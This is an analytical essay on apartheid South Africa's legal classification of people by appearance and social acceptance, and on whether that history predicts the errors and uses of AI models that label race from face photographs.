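# Racial classification by appearance in apartheid South Africa as a precedent for AI that infers race from faces

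## What is being compared, and who has compared it?

From 1950 to 1991 every person in South Africa had an official race. The *Population Registration Act* (1950) required the Director of Census to enter people in a national register as White, Coloured or Native. Officials decided doubtful cases by looking at people, questioning them and finding out how others regarded them. Under other laws, this entry determined where a person could live, work and go to school, whether they could vote, and whom they could marry. The register lost its legal basis on 28 June 1991, when the *Population Registration Act Repeal Act 114 of 1991* took effect.

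Some AI models label a photograph of a face with a race or an ethnicity. Several writers have treated apartheid South Africa's classification of people by appearance as a forerunner of these models. The resemblance is easy to see but may not be informative. The South African record is a useful precedent only if it helps someone predict how the models will go wrong or what people will do with the output.

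In *Sorting Things Out*, a book on classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) quote Muriel Horrell of the South African Institute of Race Relations, who published a description of the racial classification interviews in 1958. Officials questioned the person at the head of the queue and filled in a form while the people behind listened. The average case took about twelve minutes. Some interviewees said officials had made them turn sideways to study their profiles.

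The modern counterpart takes seconds. Customers of the software company Nyckel can send a picture to its "likely race" function. The example response on its product page, *Pretrained computer vision classifier*, gives the label "African" with a confidence of 0.92. The function forwards the picture to a general vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images in words), which picks one of two labels. Nyckel did no training on labelled faces for this function. Other programs exist only to classify faces. One is Kichkun's *race_model*, a small open-source package whose sample output gives a score for each of six categories and then a "dominant race". In it, "white" gets 99.98 and "middle eastern" 0.016. The six scores add up to 100, so some category always ranks highest, however badly all of them fit. The South African official also faced a forced choice, since the Act had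 no entry for "unclear".

### Assigning a race is not recognising a face

A race classifier is a model that takes a face image and outputs a race or ethnicity label. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes face classification, which labels features of a face such as its perceived gender or ethnicity, from face recognition, which matches an image to a specific individual. The open-source package DeepFace has a separate function for each task. Its recognition function searches a folder of pictures for the person in a given photograph, and its classification function estimates age, gender, facial expression and race without identifying the person.

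People often confuse the names of facial recognition, which identifies a person, and race classification, which assigns a person to a racial category. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of drivers on an online platform, guessed each driver's ethnicity from their name and then corrected the guess using their profile picture. It calls the second step "facial recognition", but the step was race classification because it assigned drivers to ethnic categories without identifying anyone. The step moved 2.5% of the drivers with French names and 5% of those with Arabic names into the Sub-Saharan category.

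The distinction matters because evidence about one task does not carry over to the other. The best-known figures on racial bias in face software come from the US standards agency NIST, which found in tests that many programs falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Those are recognition errors. A program that mistakes one Black woman for another has not assigned a race to either, so the NIST figures don't measure whether race labels are right.

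### Three yardsticks of error

To say that an official or a model got someone's race wrong, one needs something to hold the answer against. No physical measurement will do, because the categories come from law and custom, and both change. Three yardsticks are available:

- Self-identified race is the race a person states as their own.
- Perceived race is the race that observers assign to a person.
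- The official record is whatever a state or another institution has on file.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) uses a longer list, adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth. It includes the race a person believes others take them for, and it splits perceived race according to whether the observer has only looked at someone or has also talked with them. The South African officials both looked at people and talked with them, while a model given a photograph has only the person's appearance to go on.

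Daniel, an invented man who lives in the United States, describes himself as American Indian. Most strangers who see his photograph take him for Latino. A county jail's file still lists him as white because a clerk once entered him that way. A model with DeepFace's six categories could label his photograph Asian, white, Middle Eastern, Indian (meaning South Asian), Latino or Black. "Latino" would be correct by perceived race and "white" by the jail's record, but no label would be correct by Daniel's own account, because the list doesn't include American Indian.

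Daniel's situation is realistic. *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys* (2025) cites work by Campbell and Troyer, who used a large US survey of adolescents to compare the race respondents gave with the race interviewers wrote down. Respondents who called themselves American Indian were "uniquely likely" to be recorded as a different race.

Most research on race classifiers uses perceived race, often without saying so. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, point out that the labels in face datasets mostly come from annotators looking at pictures, not from the people in them. Perceived race is the right measure for some purposes, such as studying how people treat a face they see, where the person's own answer may not matter. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), for example, labels people as Black or non-Black with FairFace, a widely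 used race classifier, and checks the labels against human raters.

Perceived race has two weaknesses as a standard for testing a model. First, observers differ. Khan and Fu compared four datasets that use the same four category names and found that each encodes a largely distinct racial system, so the same model can be accurate on one dataset and inaccurate on another. Second, for some groups observers agree too little to provide a standard at all. In a small rating experiment, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that people could reliably label Asian, Black and white faces but not the remaining categories, which included Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian faces. It concludes that no classifier, however good, can be validated on those categories. That seems correct for perceived race, but one could still test a model on them against the race people report for themselves.

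Official records seem more reliable than either of the other yardsticks, mainly because few people ask how they were made. The best-known dispute over algorithmic fairness in the United States concerned COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, noted that the defendants' race came from the files of the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which had marked 343 cases as "Other", and that the debate had largely ignored how the office decided what to record. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how it decided, and he did not know. They also cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who observed that one person's race can vary between records within a single jurisdiction.

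A record can also overlap with self-identification. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian dataset of face videos of politicians, takes its race labels from the politicians' own declarations in official filings. The paper warns that electoral quotas and public funding may have influenced those declarations.

In apartheid South Africa the official record had the force of law, and the government could treat it as the truth about a person even after changing it. Bowker and Star retell the case of the boxer Ronnie van der Walt, whom the authorities had registered as White. When he was twenty-nine, on the eve of a big match, a board inspected him, his wife and their two children and reclassified him as Coloured. The interior minister, P.M.K. Le Roux, said, "He has never been a White person". By that standard, the old entry had always been wrong. If the board had decided that he was White, the same standard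 would have confirmed the old entry. Officials judged this way can be shown to be wrong only when they contradict themselves.

The South African system's failures show up where people disputed their classification in the register or where official decisions conflicted, whereas a race classifier's errors mostly show up as disagreements with annotators. Comparing the officials' error rate with a model's would therefore mean very little. It is easier to compare which kinds of people get inconsistent answers, and why.

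### Who has drawn the comparison

Bowker and Star made an early version of the argument, before today's race classifiers existed. They held that the South African case bears on every information system that attaches categories to people, but they called it extreme and noted that few systems classify people as comprehensively or with such consequences. Much of the later discussion draws on their chapter, so mentions of apartheid by different authors are not all independent findings. For example, Scheuerman and colleagues, who examined the documentation of 92 image databases, cite the chapter when they place face analysis in a line of older technologies for sorting people.

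Crawford and Paglen (2019) make the most direct comparison in *Excavating AI*, an essay on the pictures used to train AI systems. They discuss UTKFace, a dataset of over 20,000 faces, each labelled with a race code from zero to four for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". They write that this scheme recalls the racial classifications of the twentieth century, and give the example of apartheid's division of the population into Black, White, Coloured and Indian. (The Act of 1950 had three main categories and counted Indians within Coloured.) They stress that the South African criteria were "dubious and shifting" and that officials reclassified many people, some more than once.

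This shows that the two systems are alike in form. Both use a short fixed list of categories, assign each person to one, and rely on the assumption that a face shows which one applies. Crawford and Paglen's essay neither measures nor predicts errors. It also leaves out what may be the closest parallel. The Act defined a Coloured person as anyone who was neither White nor Native, and "Others" in UTKFace is likewise a category for whoever is left over. A leftover category has no typical appearance, which is a reason to expect trouble with it in both systems.

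Reza Rassool, who was born in South Africa under apartheid, wrote ASIS International's *Beyond Classification* as chief technology officer of RealNetworks, a company that sells face recognition. He says that his experience of classification led the company not to label people by race when it built its product. He distinguishes labels that people choose, which can express pride, from labels that others impose. He also says that leaving out race labels reduces bias in recognition, but he is describing his own company's product, and the article gives no figures to support this claim.

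Rassool goes further and likens a model that infers race from a face to one that infers a person's star sign. The comparison is defensible as a remark about biology but wrong as a prediction about performance. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found in a rating experiment that observers agree well on many faces, and a model can learn to reproduce what they agree on, which nobody can do with star signs. In apartheid South Africa, too, only a minority of people's classifications were ever disputed.

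Hanna and colleagues argue more broadly that states developed racial categories to govern, tax and exclude people. They write that much of early social statistics grew out of eugenics, which then shaped census-taking in the United States, Canada, Latin America and South Africa. They conclude that one cannot separate a classification from whoever makes it and the pressures they work under. They want researchers to state which dimension of race they are measuring, and why. They do not recommend abolishing racial categories, because race affects people's lives whether or not a dataset records it. On this view, apartheid is a severe case of a common practice, and a race classifier may owe as much to the US census as to apartheid classification.

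Recent writing adds little to the comparison. Third Bit's *The Construction of Race*, a blog essay from May 2026, opens with the South African Race Classification Board and moves on to present-day algorithms. Its examples are hiring models, tools that predict reoffending and content moderation, all of which absorb bias from the institutions that produced their data but don't need to assign anyone a race. Daily Maverick's *The rise of machines and digital apartheid* (2021) is looser still, applying the phrase "digital apartheid" to discrimination by software in general. Published attempts to refute the narrower comparison, between apartheid classification and AI that infers race from faces, are hard to find, probably because few people have stated it precisely enough to refute.

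### Two claims to test

Two separate claims often appear together in this literature. The first, about errors, is that the cases in which South African officials failed or contradicted one another predict the cases in which race classifiers will do so. The second, about uses, is that what the South African state did with official race predicts what governments and companies will do with race labels taken from faces. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a classifier that always matched how people describe their own race would refute the claim about errors, but it would also be a better tool for a government intent on segregation.

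The claim about errors would be weaker if models failed mainly on blurred, dark or badly angled pictures rather than on borderline cases, meaning people whom observers or rules place in different categories. It would also be weaker if independently built models gave the same answers for those people, since contradictions between deciders are so prominent in the South African record. Errors on borderline cases would be expected even without that record, because any procedure that sorts gradual variation into a few categories will err most near the boundaries. The record adds something only if it supports more specific predictions, for instance that errors will concentrate in the leftover category, or that a person's clothes and company will change the answer.

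The plainest evidence against the claim about uses would be years of easy access to race classifiers with few cases of anyone using them to exclude or police people. Evidence that discrimination relies on other data would also weaken the claim. Benthall and Haynes describe how Facebook let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", a category it inferred from the pages and posts people engaged with, not from their faces. ProPublica showed that advertisers could use this category to keep housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian users. In South Africa, the state already meant to segregate and needed a register to do it. Parliament passed the Population Registration Act in the same year as the Group Areas Act, which segregated where people lived. If harmful uses of race classifiers appear only where a government or company already has a policy of segregating or excluding people,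 then the policy predicts the use, and the likeness between an official's glance and a model's output adds little to that prediction.

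## How did apartheid officials decide a person's race?

The Population Registration Act had two tests of race, appearance and general acceptance, meaning the race other people took a person to be. General acceptance was the stronger test. Until 1962, appearance could settle whether someone was White only if the evidence of general acceptance was missing or divided.

### The two tests in the Act of 1950

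South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a white person as someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as a white person". It excluded anyone who looked obviously white but was generally accepted as coloured. A native was someone who "in fact is or is generally accepted as" a member of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa". A coloured person was anyone who was neither white nor native. The Act did not define "obviously" or "generally accepted".

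The table shows how this rule and its 1962 replacement would classify people on the border between White and Coloured. The last column is for people who have not admitted to being Coloured or Native by descent, since the 1962 rule treated such admissions separately.

| Appearance | Others accept the person as | Result from 1950 | Result from 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously white | White | White | White |
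| Obviously white | Coloured | Coloured | Coloured |
| Unclear | White | White | White |
| Unclear | Coloured | Coloured | Coloured |
| Obviously not white | White | White | Not White |
| Obviously not white | Coloured | Coloured | Coloured |

In the 1950 column, the result always matches the person's acceptance. Appearance mattered only when acceptance was unclear, in which case the Act presumed that a person who obviously looked white was White until someone proved otherwise. The Minister of the Interior, Jan de Klerk, told the House of Assembly in 1962 that acceptance had been "decisive" in all classifications, and that the state had to register as White anyone who could prove such acceptance, "whatever his appearance may be".

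The border between Coloured and Native worked differently, because the definition of a native did not mention appearance. Officials could treat someone's looks as evidence of what the person "in fact" was, but the Act gave them no visual test. Yet several of the physical tests that people later described, including most versions of the pencil-in-the-hair test, concern this border.

The definitions also overlapped. Someone who looked obviously white but whom others accepted as Native met both definitions, and the Act had no rule for choosing between them.

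Ancestry played little part in deciding who was White. A press report from December 1961, *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White*, describes a family's appeal under the 1950 wording. The judge, Mr Justice Snyman, asked, "What is a white person? How can I judge?" before the family's six children filed past him. He thought the evidence cast doubt on whether the father was white by descent, but he ruled for the family because he thought the man had the features of a European from the Mediterranean coast.

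### How the rules changed

Later accounts often misdate the rules, but most of the confusion can be cleared up by checking the statutes. The original Act let anyone object to a classification "at any time". People could also object to someone else's, for a deposit of ten pounds that they lost if the objection failed. A 1956 amendment cut the period to thirty days. Bowker and Star treat this limit as part of the original Act, but in 1950 the thirty days applied only to appeals from a board to the Supreme Court.

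Judges treated the new deadline as flexible and excused delays of up to five years. Parliament therefore made it strict in 1962, though the minister could grant extensions of up to a year. In 1967 it also stopped people from objecting to any classification except their own or that of a child in their care. The official in charge of the register had no deadline and could reopen a case whenever the entry seemed wrong, unless a board had decided it.

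A proclamation divided the "Coloured" category into smaller groups in 1959. The Act had empowered the Governor-General from the start to subdivide both Coloured people and Natives. SAHA's *An appalling "science"*, a history of race classification from the South African History Archive, lists Cape Coloured, Cape Malay, Griqua, Chinese and "other coloured" among the groups. The Parliament of South Africa's *Population Registration Act, 1950* (1950), in a consolidated version with amendments up to April 1973, still has only three main categories, but officials counted Asians separately. In 1962 De Klerk reported that his department had issued identity cards to 704,505 Coloureds and 171,744 "Asiatics".

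The government seems to have doubted whether its racial subdivisions would survive a court challenge. In 1967 Parliament allowed new proclamations to take effect retroactively from July 1950, and a year later it passed an act validating the latest proclamation (Republic of South Africa, 1968).

The biggest change to the definition of "white" followed the case of David Song of Durban (the name in the parliamentary record, though some later accounts call him David Wong). He came from Canton, said openly that all his ancestry was Chinese and, by De Klerk's account, obviously looked Chinese. White acquaintances swore that people accepted him as White. That was enough under the 1950 definition, so the state registered him as White. According to press reports that De Klerk cited, Song wanted the classification because being White was more convenient in South Africa.

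De Klerk conceded that the law had allowed this but rejected the affidavits as untrue. He challenged members to take Song to Cape Town, Pretoria or Johannesburg and find out what the public there thought of him. Song's friends had described how people who knew him treated him, but De Klerk's challenge changed the meaning of "acceptance" to what strangers would think of him, and they would have little to judge by except his appearance.

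Under the 1962 amendment, a person counted as White if they obviously looked white and others did not generally accept them as Coloured, or if others accepted them as White and they did not obviously look otherwise. In the table, this changed only Song's row.

The amendment also excluded from the White category anyone who "freely and voluntarily" admitted to being Coloured or Native by descent, unless the admission proved false. De Klerk added this exception because of a Mrs Singh, who had broken the ban on mixed marriages by marrying an Indian man. Without the exception, she could have got around the ban by declaring that she was not White.

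In a 1967 legal article that Bowker and Star quote, Bamford says a tribunal should now begin with the person's appearance, which had previously been a fallback. If the person was obviously white, the presumption of whiteness applied. If the person was obviously not white, the inquiry ended. The tribunal considered general acceptance only in the remaining cases.

### "Habits, education and speech"

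The next amendment appeared in the Republic of South Africa's *Government Gazette Extraordinary* (1967) on 19 May. It required officials deciding whether someone looked obviously white to take into account the person's "habits, education and speech and deportment and demeanour in general".

The 1967 amendment added this clause as a new subsection, and the original 1950 Act contained nothing like it. Deborah Posel's influential article on apartheid classification, *What's in a name?* (2001), mistakenly quotes the clause as part of the 1950 Act. She probably worked from a consolidated text, since her footnote cites section 1(2), which did not exist before 1967.

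In 1955, no clause yet made a man's clothes or sport part of his appearance, so an official who held these against him was either stretching the meaning of "appearance" or treating them as signs of acceptance. The idea that social habits should count was older than the clause. Posel quotes a December 1949 report in *The Star* in which the Minister of the Interior said that "racial appearance and social habits, not birth certificates" had to decide.

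The 1967 amendment also made acceptance as White harder to prove by requiring it at home, at work, in social life and within the person's own family. Anyone who could not prove acceptance as White or as Bantu (the official term that had replaced "Native" in 1964) was legally presumed to be accepted as Coloured, unless they obviously looked African. Parliament removed the exception based on appearance in 1969.

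The same amendment added rules based on descent. A child whose parents were both White, both Coloured or both Bantu was classified as they were. A child with one White parent and one parent who was not White was Coloured. The amendment had no rule for a child with one Coloured and one Bantu parent. In 1969 Parliament added that nobody with a Coloured or Bantu parent could be White, and that the child of a Coloured father belonged to the father's group. There was still no rule for a child with a Bantu father and a Coloured mother.

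The descent rules relied on how officials had classified the parents and required no other evidence of ancestry. A child's race therefore depended on entries that officials had made earlier based on appearance and social acceptance, and any mistake in a parent's entry passed to the child until someone corrected it.

### From census form to identity card

Officials built the register from the census of 1951. According to Posel, the government hired temporary census-takers and used the jobs to reward loyal white supporters of the ruling National Party. Many had been unemployed and had little education. One senior official later referred to such classifiers as "raw teams". A member of parliament had complained in 1950 that the work would fall to "quite ordinary and untrained persons", but the Act's test required no training because it defined race as whatever ordinary people took it to be.

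Posel writes that each completed form went to the Director of Census with a photograph, to be used in deciding the person's race. The census-taker's own judgment, sent with the form, usually decided the classification. The Act required everyone aged sixteen or over to supply two copies of a photograph at their own expense, but these were for the identity card and the register, not for deciding race. Judging race from a photograph was the closest thing in the South African system to what a race classifier does today, but officials seem to have relied on it very little.

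In 1962, De Klerk gave parliament a different account of the census, saying that individuals had filled in the forms themselves. Both accounts may be partly true, since a census-taker could have prompted or overruled what people wrote. De Klerk complained that the forms contained inaccurate racial descriptions.

The census did not reach everyone, and in 1953 the Director delegated his classification power to all officials of the Department of Native Affairs. Teams went to workplaces, railway stations and residential areas. The delegation may have lacked a sound legal basis. In 1973 Parliament widened the definition of the responsible official to include any state employee acting on delegated authority and backdated the change to July 1953. The consolidated Act also provided that a classification was not invalid merely because the person who made it lacked authority.

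These field teams, and the offices that handled doubtful cases, held the interviews of about twelve minutes that Muriel Horrell described in 1958. According to her list, quoted by SAHA, officials asked about ancestry, friends, way of life, schools and jobs, and examined complexion, eyes, hair, features and bone structure. They could also call in any living relative, even a grandparent, to be questioned and examined in the same way. Lawyers could attend inquiries at the Population Registration Office, but they hesitated to object to a question for fear of antagonising the official.

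Officials did not always reach a decision after looking at someone. In February 1958 the *Cape Times* reported on a "Mr B", whose story SAHA retells. He could not marry his white fiancée because of an entry on his birth certificate. Officials in Cape Town examined him, wrote down the colour of his hair, eyes and skin, and sent the details to Pretoria, but nothing happened. He travelled to Pretoria and eventually obtained an affidavit from an influential man who vouched that he was European. The officials then changed the certificate.

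By 1962 such vouching followed set rules. At first an applicant needed statements from one or two people on a list that included police commanders, school principals, ministers of religion, employers and members of parliament, and from two friends of the family. De Klerk's department later required three people from the list in most cases. In doubtful cases the friends also had to swear that they accepted the applicant socially as a member of their own race. De Klerk explained that accepting someone as White had to mean admitting them to one's home as an equal.

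Some people never met the official who classified them. For *The Population Registration Act and Popular Understandings of Race*, Jagarnath (2005) interviewed residents of Sydenham, a formerly Coloured suburb of Durban. One of them, Roy, who was 71, remembered only filling in a few forms and then receiving his classification by post. It was "Cape Coloured", which surprised him because he had never been to Cape Town. This is one man's memory of events decades earlier, but it fits the scale of the work, since officials had to classify millions of people and could question only a fraction of them.

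The work took far longer than a census. Twelve years after the Act, De Klerk estimated that 40,000 Whites, 111,000 Coloureds and 108,000 Asians still had no identity card. That was about 2% of the Whites, 14% of the Coloureds and 39% of the Asians due to receive one. He blamed the delay on changes of address.

### Looking at the body

No regulation specified which physical features officials should examine, and Posel found that each official had preferred ones. One magistrate relied on the skin on the inside of the arm. Others cited high cheekbones (supposedly a Coloured trait), a shiny face, the eyelids, the fingernails or the pigmentation of the genitals. One official claimed he could recognise a Coloured man with certainty by how the man spat.

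Most of these examples are older than the register. Posel cites a parliamentary debate of May 1949 for the shiny face, the eyelids, the nails and the genital examinations, a newspaper report of April 1950 for the arm and the cheekbones, and a Senate debate three weeks before the Act became law for the spitting. The examples are good evidence of what magistrates and politicians already believed about racial differences, and many of the later classifiers probably shared those beliefs. But they don't show that anyone compiling the register used these tests.

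The evidence about earlobes and hair is better. In August 1955 at least two newspapers reported on the belief that Natives had softer earlobes than Coloured people, and one included accounts from people whose earlobes officials had felt. Officials sometimes used combs to test how curly a person's hair was, and barbers testified about hair texture when people appealed their classification. Bowker and Star also mention expert evidence from a South African Trichological Institute, presumably a body that studied hair.

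They also reproduce a scale for comparing skin colours, which they call one of the technologies of race discrimination. The scale comes from a 1958 school textbook. This suggests that schools taught children to grade skin colour, but it is weak evidence that officials used such a scale.

The pencil test is the best-known check and one of the hardest to document. It appears neither in the Act of 1950 nor in the 1967 rules on appearance. Bowker and Star write that many people who went through reclassification described it, but the account they quote comes from the writer Sowden, who heard it from an elderly black woman. She said the police put a pencil in a person's hair and made them bend down. If the pencil stayed in, the person could not be Coloured. Jagarnath quotes a later account by the historian Du Pré, in which the person had to shake their head and was classified as Coloured if the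 pencil fell out or Native if it stayed in. Posel instead describes the test as a way of separating white from non-white.

Accounts of the pencil test differ on who carried it out, how, and even which racial groups it was meant to separate. These differences suggest an informal trick that passed between offices and police stations rather than a standard procedure. The lack of official paperwork proves little either way because, as Posel notes, nobody kept a central record of how classifiers reached their decisions. Some officials and policemen probably did use pencils, but how often is unknown.

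Du Pré also describes a language test disguised as a physical one, in which the official pinched the person. The official classified someone who cried "ouch" as Native and someone who cried "eina", the Afrikaans equivalent, as Coloured.

### Judging a way of life

Classifiers spent much of the interview on questions unrelated to the body, such as where a person had gone to school, where they and their friends lived, and whom their children played with. Horrell warned that a man registered as White who spent his free time with Coloured friends risked reclassification. She thought one aim of the policy was to discourage such friendships.

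A person's work counted heavily in deciding their race. Officials gave special weight to employers' statements because they assumed an employer must have established a worker's race before hiring him for a job reserved for one group. In Cape Town, an appeal board counted a man's waiter's uniform against him because waiters were usually Coloured. Officials could also consider wages, literacy, surname, religion and a spouse's race, and well-dressed people tended to get more favourable classifications than shabbily dressed ones.

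Some of the questions were about trivial habits. Horrell heard that officials had asked people whether they ate porridge and whether they slept on the floor or in a bed. In July 1956 the *Cape Times* reported on methods said to be in use in Johannesburg for telling Coloured men from Natives. Playing rugby or having a high bed marked a man as Coloured, while playing soccer or having a low bed marked him as Native. Drinking sorghum beer also suggested that a person was Native, and buying "European liquor" could suggest that they were White.

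Many of these signs were products of earlier segregation in schools, neighbourhoods and jobs. An official who inferred a man's race from his job was often repeating a guess that an employer had made years before. A person's school, address and workplace often agreed because one early judgement had carried over from each to the next, though the agreement looked like independent confirmation.

People who challenged a classification had to argue in the same terms. Posel quotes from the appeals of several people whom officials had recorded as Native but who said they were Coloured. They or their witnesses pointed to straight hair, hairless arms, speaking Afrikaans the way Coloured people did, and lunches of meat, rice and vegetables. Stephen Goliath mentioned a Scout troop that had no Native members. Martha Goliath, who gave evidence for her relative Jacob, said she did not know how the facial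 features of Natives and Coloureds differed. She said in Afrikaans that she knew only how her family lived.

### The case of Willie Vickerman

Willie Vickerman considered himself Coloured, but an official classified him as Native. Posel's account is based on a statement Vickerman made in 1955, so the official's reasons are reported by Vickerman, who disagreed with them.

Vickerman had a strong case under general acceptance, the test that ministers called decisive. He had attended Coloured schools, which had presumably taken him for Coloured when they admitted him. He had also lived in Coloured areas and worked in jobs that usually went to Coloured men, which suggested that his neighbours and employers took him for Coloured too.

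But Vickerman's wife was Native, and classifiers often let a spouse's race decide a doubtful case because they assumed that people married within their own race. A marriage is some evidence of the company a person keeps, but little evidence of how people in general regard him. Vickerman also came from Bechuanaland, now Botswana, and the official believed that only Natives came from there. Birthplace has no bearing on appearance or acceptance, so it could matter only to what Vickerman "in fact" was, and the official based that judgment on a general impression of Bechuanaland.

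Vickerman's schools, neighbourhoods and jobs suggested he was Coloured, while his wife and birthplace suggested he was Native, and the official classified him as Native. Posel's account of the decision does not mention his face. The official broke no rule, because the Act did not list these signs or rank them. Another official who gave more weight to schools than to spouses could have classified Vickerman as Coloured with just as much legal support.

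### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Posel argues that apartheid's lawmakers considered a biological definition of race and rejected it, despite apartheid's reputation for having rested on a science of race. In the Senate debate of June 1950, one speaker insisted that the state must "take blood into consideration", since otherwise people of mixed ancestry would enter the White group merely because others accepted them. The Population Registration Act used social acceptance as a criterion instead of blood. In 1951 the Department of Native Affairs wrote that trying to determine everyone's race precisely would be an "uneconomical waste of time and money".

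Ancestry had other drawbacks as a test. De Klerk pointed out that some provinces had recorded race in their registers of births and deaths only since 1915. Investigating descent would also have put many white families at risk. Speakers in the 1950 debates admitted that few people could rule out mixed ancestry, and De Klerk said in 1962 that the Act was never meant to start a "witch-hunt" over distant ancestors.

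Posel argues that the vagueness made the system more powerful. Officials did not have to prove anything, because the law treated their common sense as knowledge. Since any detail of a person's life could count as evidence of race, people came to see race in everything. Her companion article of the same year, *Race as Common Sense*, adds that the architects of the policy openly regarded racial categories as constructs, and that this contributed to the enormous power of the classifiers. Landis had argued in 1961 that the ambiguity was intentional because it shifted the burden of proof onto the individual, a view that Bowker and Star report with approval.

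The earlobe and comb tests are consistent with Posel's account, in which officials mixed beliefs about bodies with beliefs about class and culture and treated each as proof of the other. They had no scientific method. Bowker and Star quote a speaker at a 1952 medico-legal meeting in Johannesburg who remarked that a policeman or a tram conductor could assess race "with greater conviction" than a geneticist.

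There is strong evidence that lawmakers deliberately avoided a scientific definition of race. The evidence that they chose a vague one to give officials more power is weaker, since the reasons they stated were cost, poor records and the protection of white families. They also became less tolerant of vagueness over time. It caused the government little trouble while officials were exploiting it, but after David Song and his friends did so, Parliament changed the definition of "white" within months and tightened it again in 1967 and 1969. Each amendment made it harder to qualify as White, but none specified what a white person looks like.

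## Where did the officials' decisions fail or contradict one another?

The Population Registration Act was vague enough for officials to contradict one another without breaking the law. Nobody counted how often officials contradicted one another. The government published figures only for disputed cases and reclassifications (official changes to a person's registered race), and later writers have sometimes drawn conclusions that these figures don't support.

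### What the figures count

On 9 May 1956 the Minister of the Interior told parliament that officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which someone had objected to the race a person claimed. They had classified 1,182 of these people as White, 9,642 as Coloured and 7,645 as Native. Horrell (1956), in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa*, noted that the minister had not said which race each person claimed. Some of the 9,642 may have wanted to be classified as White, and others may have feared being classified as Native, so the figure doesn't show how many people were refused the race they claimed. Most of these cases are unlikely to have been formal appeals, since the appeal board heard only about 200 when it sat in Johannesburg in April 1956.

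The minister also said that officials had already come across 90,000 borderline cases. Bowker and Star write that approximately 100,000 people applied for reclassification and that few succeeded. That many applications seems implausible. One of the two sources they cite dates from 1958, which would put a large share of the applications within eight years of the Act. Yet in March 1967 the minister told the House of Assembly that only 353 appeals were waiting for a hearing, 242 of them in the Cape Province. The 100,000 is probably the minister's 90,000, updated and rounded. If so, it is an estimate of how many people officials found hard to classify, and most of them may never have applied. An estimate of that size is believable, because SAHA cites a newspaper report from the end of 1961 that at least 20,000 people in the Cape Peninsula were still uncertain whether they were officially White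 or Coloured.

The 1968 figures are more informative because they separate the changes people asked for from the rest. Bowker and Star reprint the figures from one of Horrell's later surveys.

| Change in 1968 | Total | At the person's request | Not at the person's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Coloured | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Coloured to White | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 | 26 |
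| Bantu to Coloured | 136 | 136 | 0 |
| All | 265 | 231 | 34 |

All 227 people who moved to a more privileged group had asked to. Of the 38 who moved to a less privileged one, 34 had not asked. That year, at least, officials looked for people classified too high but left those classified too low to contest it themselves. The totals therefore depend as much on who looked for errors as on how many classifications were wrong.

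The numbers were higher in the 1980s. Bowker and Star give 997 reclassifications for 1981–82, 690 for 1983 and 795 for 1984. In 1984, 518 people went from Coloured to White, two Whites became Chinese and one became Indian. Bowker and Star report that 89 Africans became Coloured and five Coloured people became African, but SAHA's list for that year has the 89 moving from Coloured to African. Bowker and Star's version is more likely because it fits the pattern of 1968. Still, sizeable movement the other way was possible, since 40 Coloured people became Black in *Time* magazine's list for another year. Neither list for 1984 accounts for all 795 people. The rest probably include changes such as Malay to White, which also appear in *Time*'s list.

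Every change in the 1968 table and the 1984 lists involved the Coloured category, which officially included Chinese and Indian subgroups, and nobody moved directly between White and Black. This is partly because Coloured was the leftover category, so people who no longer qualified as White or Black were usually classified as Coloured.

### Why reclassifications are not an error rate

The reclassification figures include only people who got an entry changed. Many others had grounds for a change but lacked the money or time to pursue it.

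Bowker and Star quote Horrell's account of a Cape Town family whom officials classified as Coloured in 1961. The eldest daughter postponed her marriage to a white man. The second daughter left her white school and studied by correspondence for eight years, because attending a Coloured school could have counted as evidence against the family. A stranger who had read about them in a newspaper eventually lent them R500 for an appeal, which they won. If they had been unable to pay, the classification would have stood and nobody would have counted it as a mistake.

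According to Bowker and Star, the average wait for an appeal was fourteen months. Until September 1955, many people had to live under the disputed classification while they waited, and those classified as Native had to carry a pass. Horrell writes that after a public outcry, the minister agreed to suspend rulings during an appeal. Some people still abandoned their appeals. The boxer Ronnie van der Walt lodged one, but an investigation of his family would have uncovered his wife's Coloured ancestry, and he could have been prosecuted for living with her. SAHA reports that he moved to Britain before the board heard his case.

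In 1956, Horrell found it difficult even to guess what proportion of appeals succeeded, because most appellants chose a closed hearing. Later hearings were usually private too. The journalist John Pilger bribed officials to let him watch a day of hearings in Cape Town in the late 1960s.

Some people wanted the doubtful classifications they received. Horrell described a Mr T., who looked obviously Coloured and whose sons had served in the army as Europeans. He reportedly asked the official to classify him as African so that he could keep trading in an African township, and the official did. Other people may have bought the classification they wanted. In December 1971 the authorities charged a man from Lansdowne with paying an official R300 for a white identity card.

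Some reclassifications corrected no mistake, so in this respect their number overstates the errors. *Negotiating racial boundaries*, Erasmus's study of published court judgments, describes a 1966 ruling that acceptance had to be judged at the time of the person's objection or of the inquiry. Someone could therefore be correctly classified as Coloured one year and as White some years later.

### Boards and courts

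People who disputed a classification sent a sworn statement to the Director of Census or, in later years, the Secretary for the Interior, who passed it to a board of at least three people. They could bring a lawyer, submit evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but the board did not follow the ordinary rules of court, and its members could ask whatever they liked. At one hearing that Pilger watched, the board questioned a poor white family for more than an hour about parents and grandparents because one son had dark skin, then accepted that the family was White by descent. People who lost could appeal to a local or provincial division of the Supreme Court, and from there to its Appellate Division.

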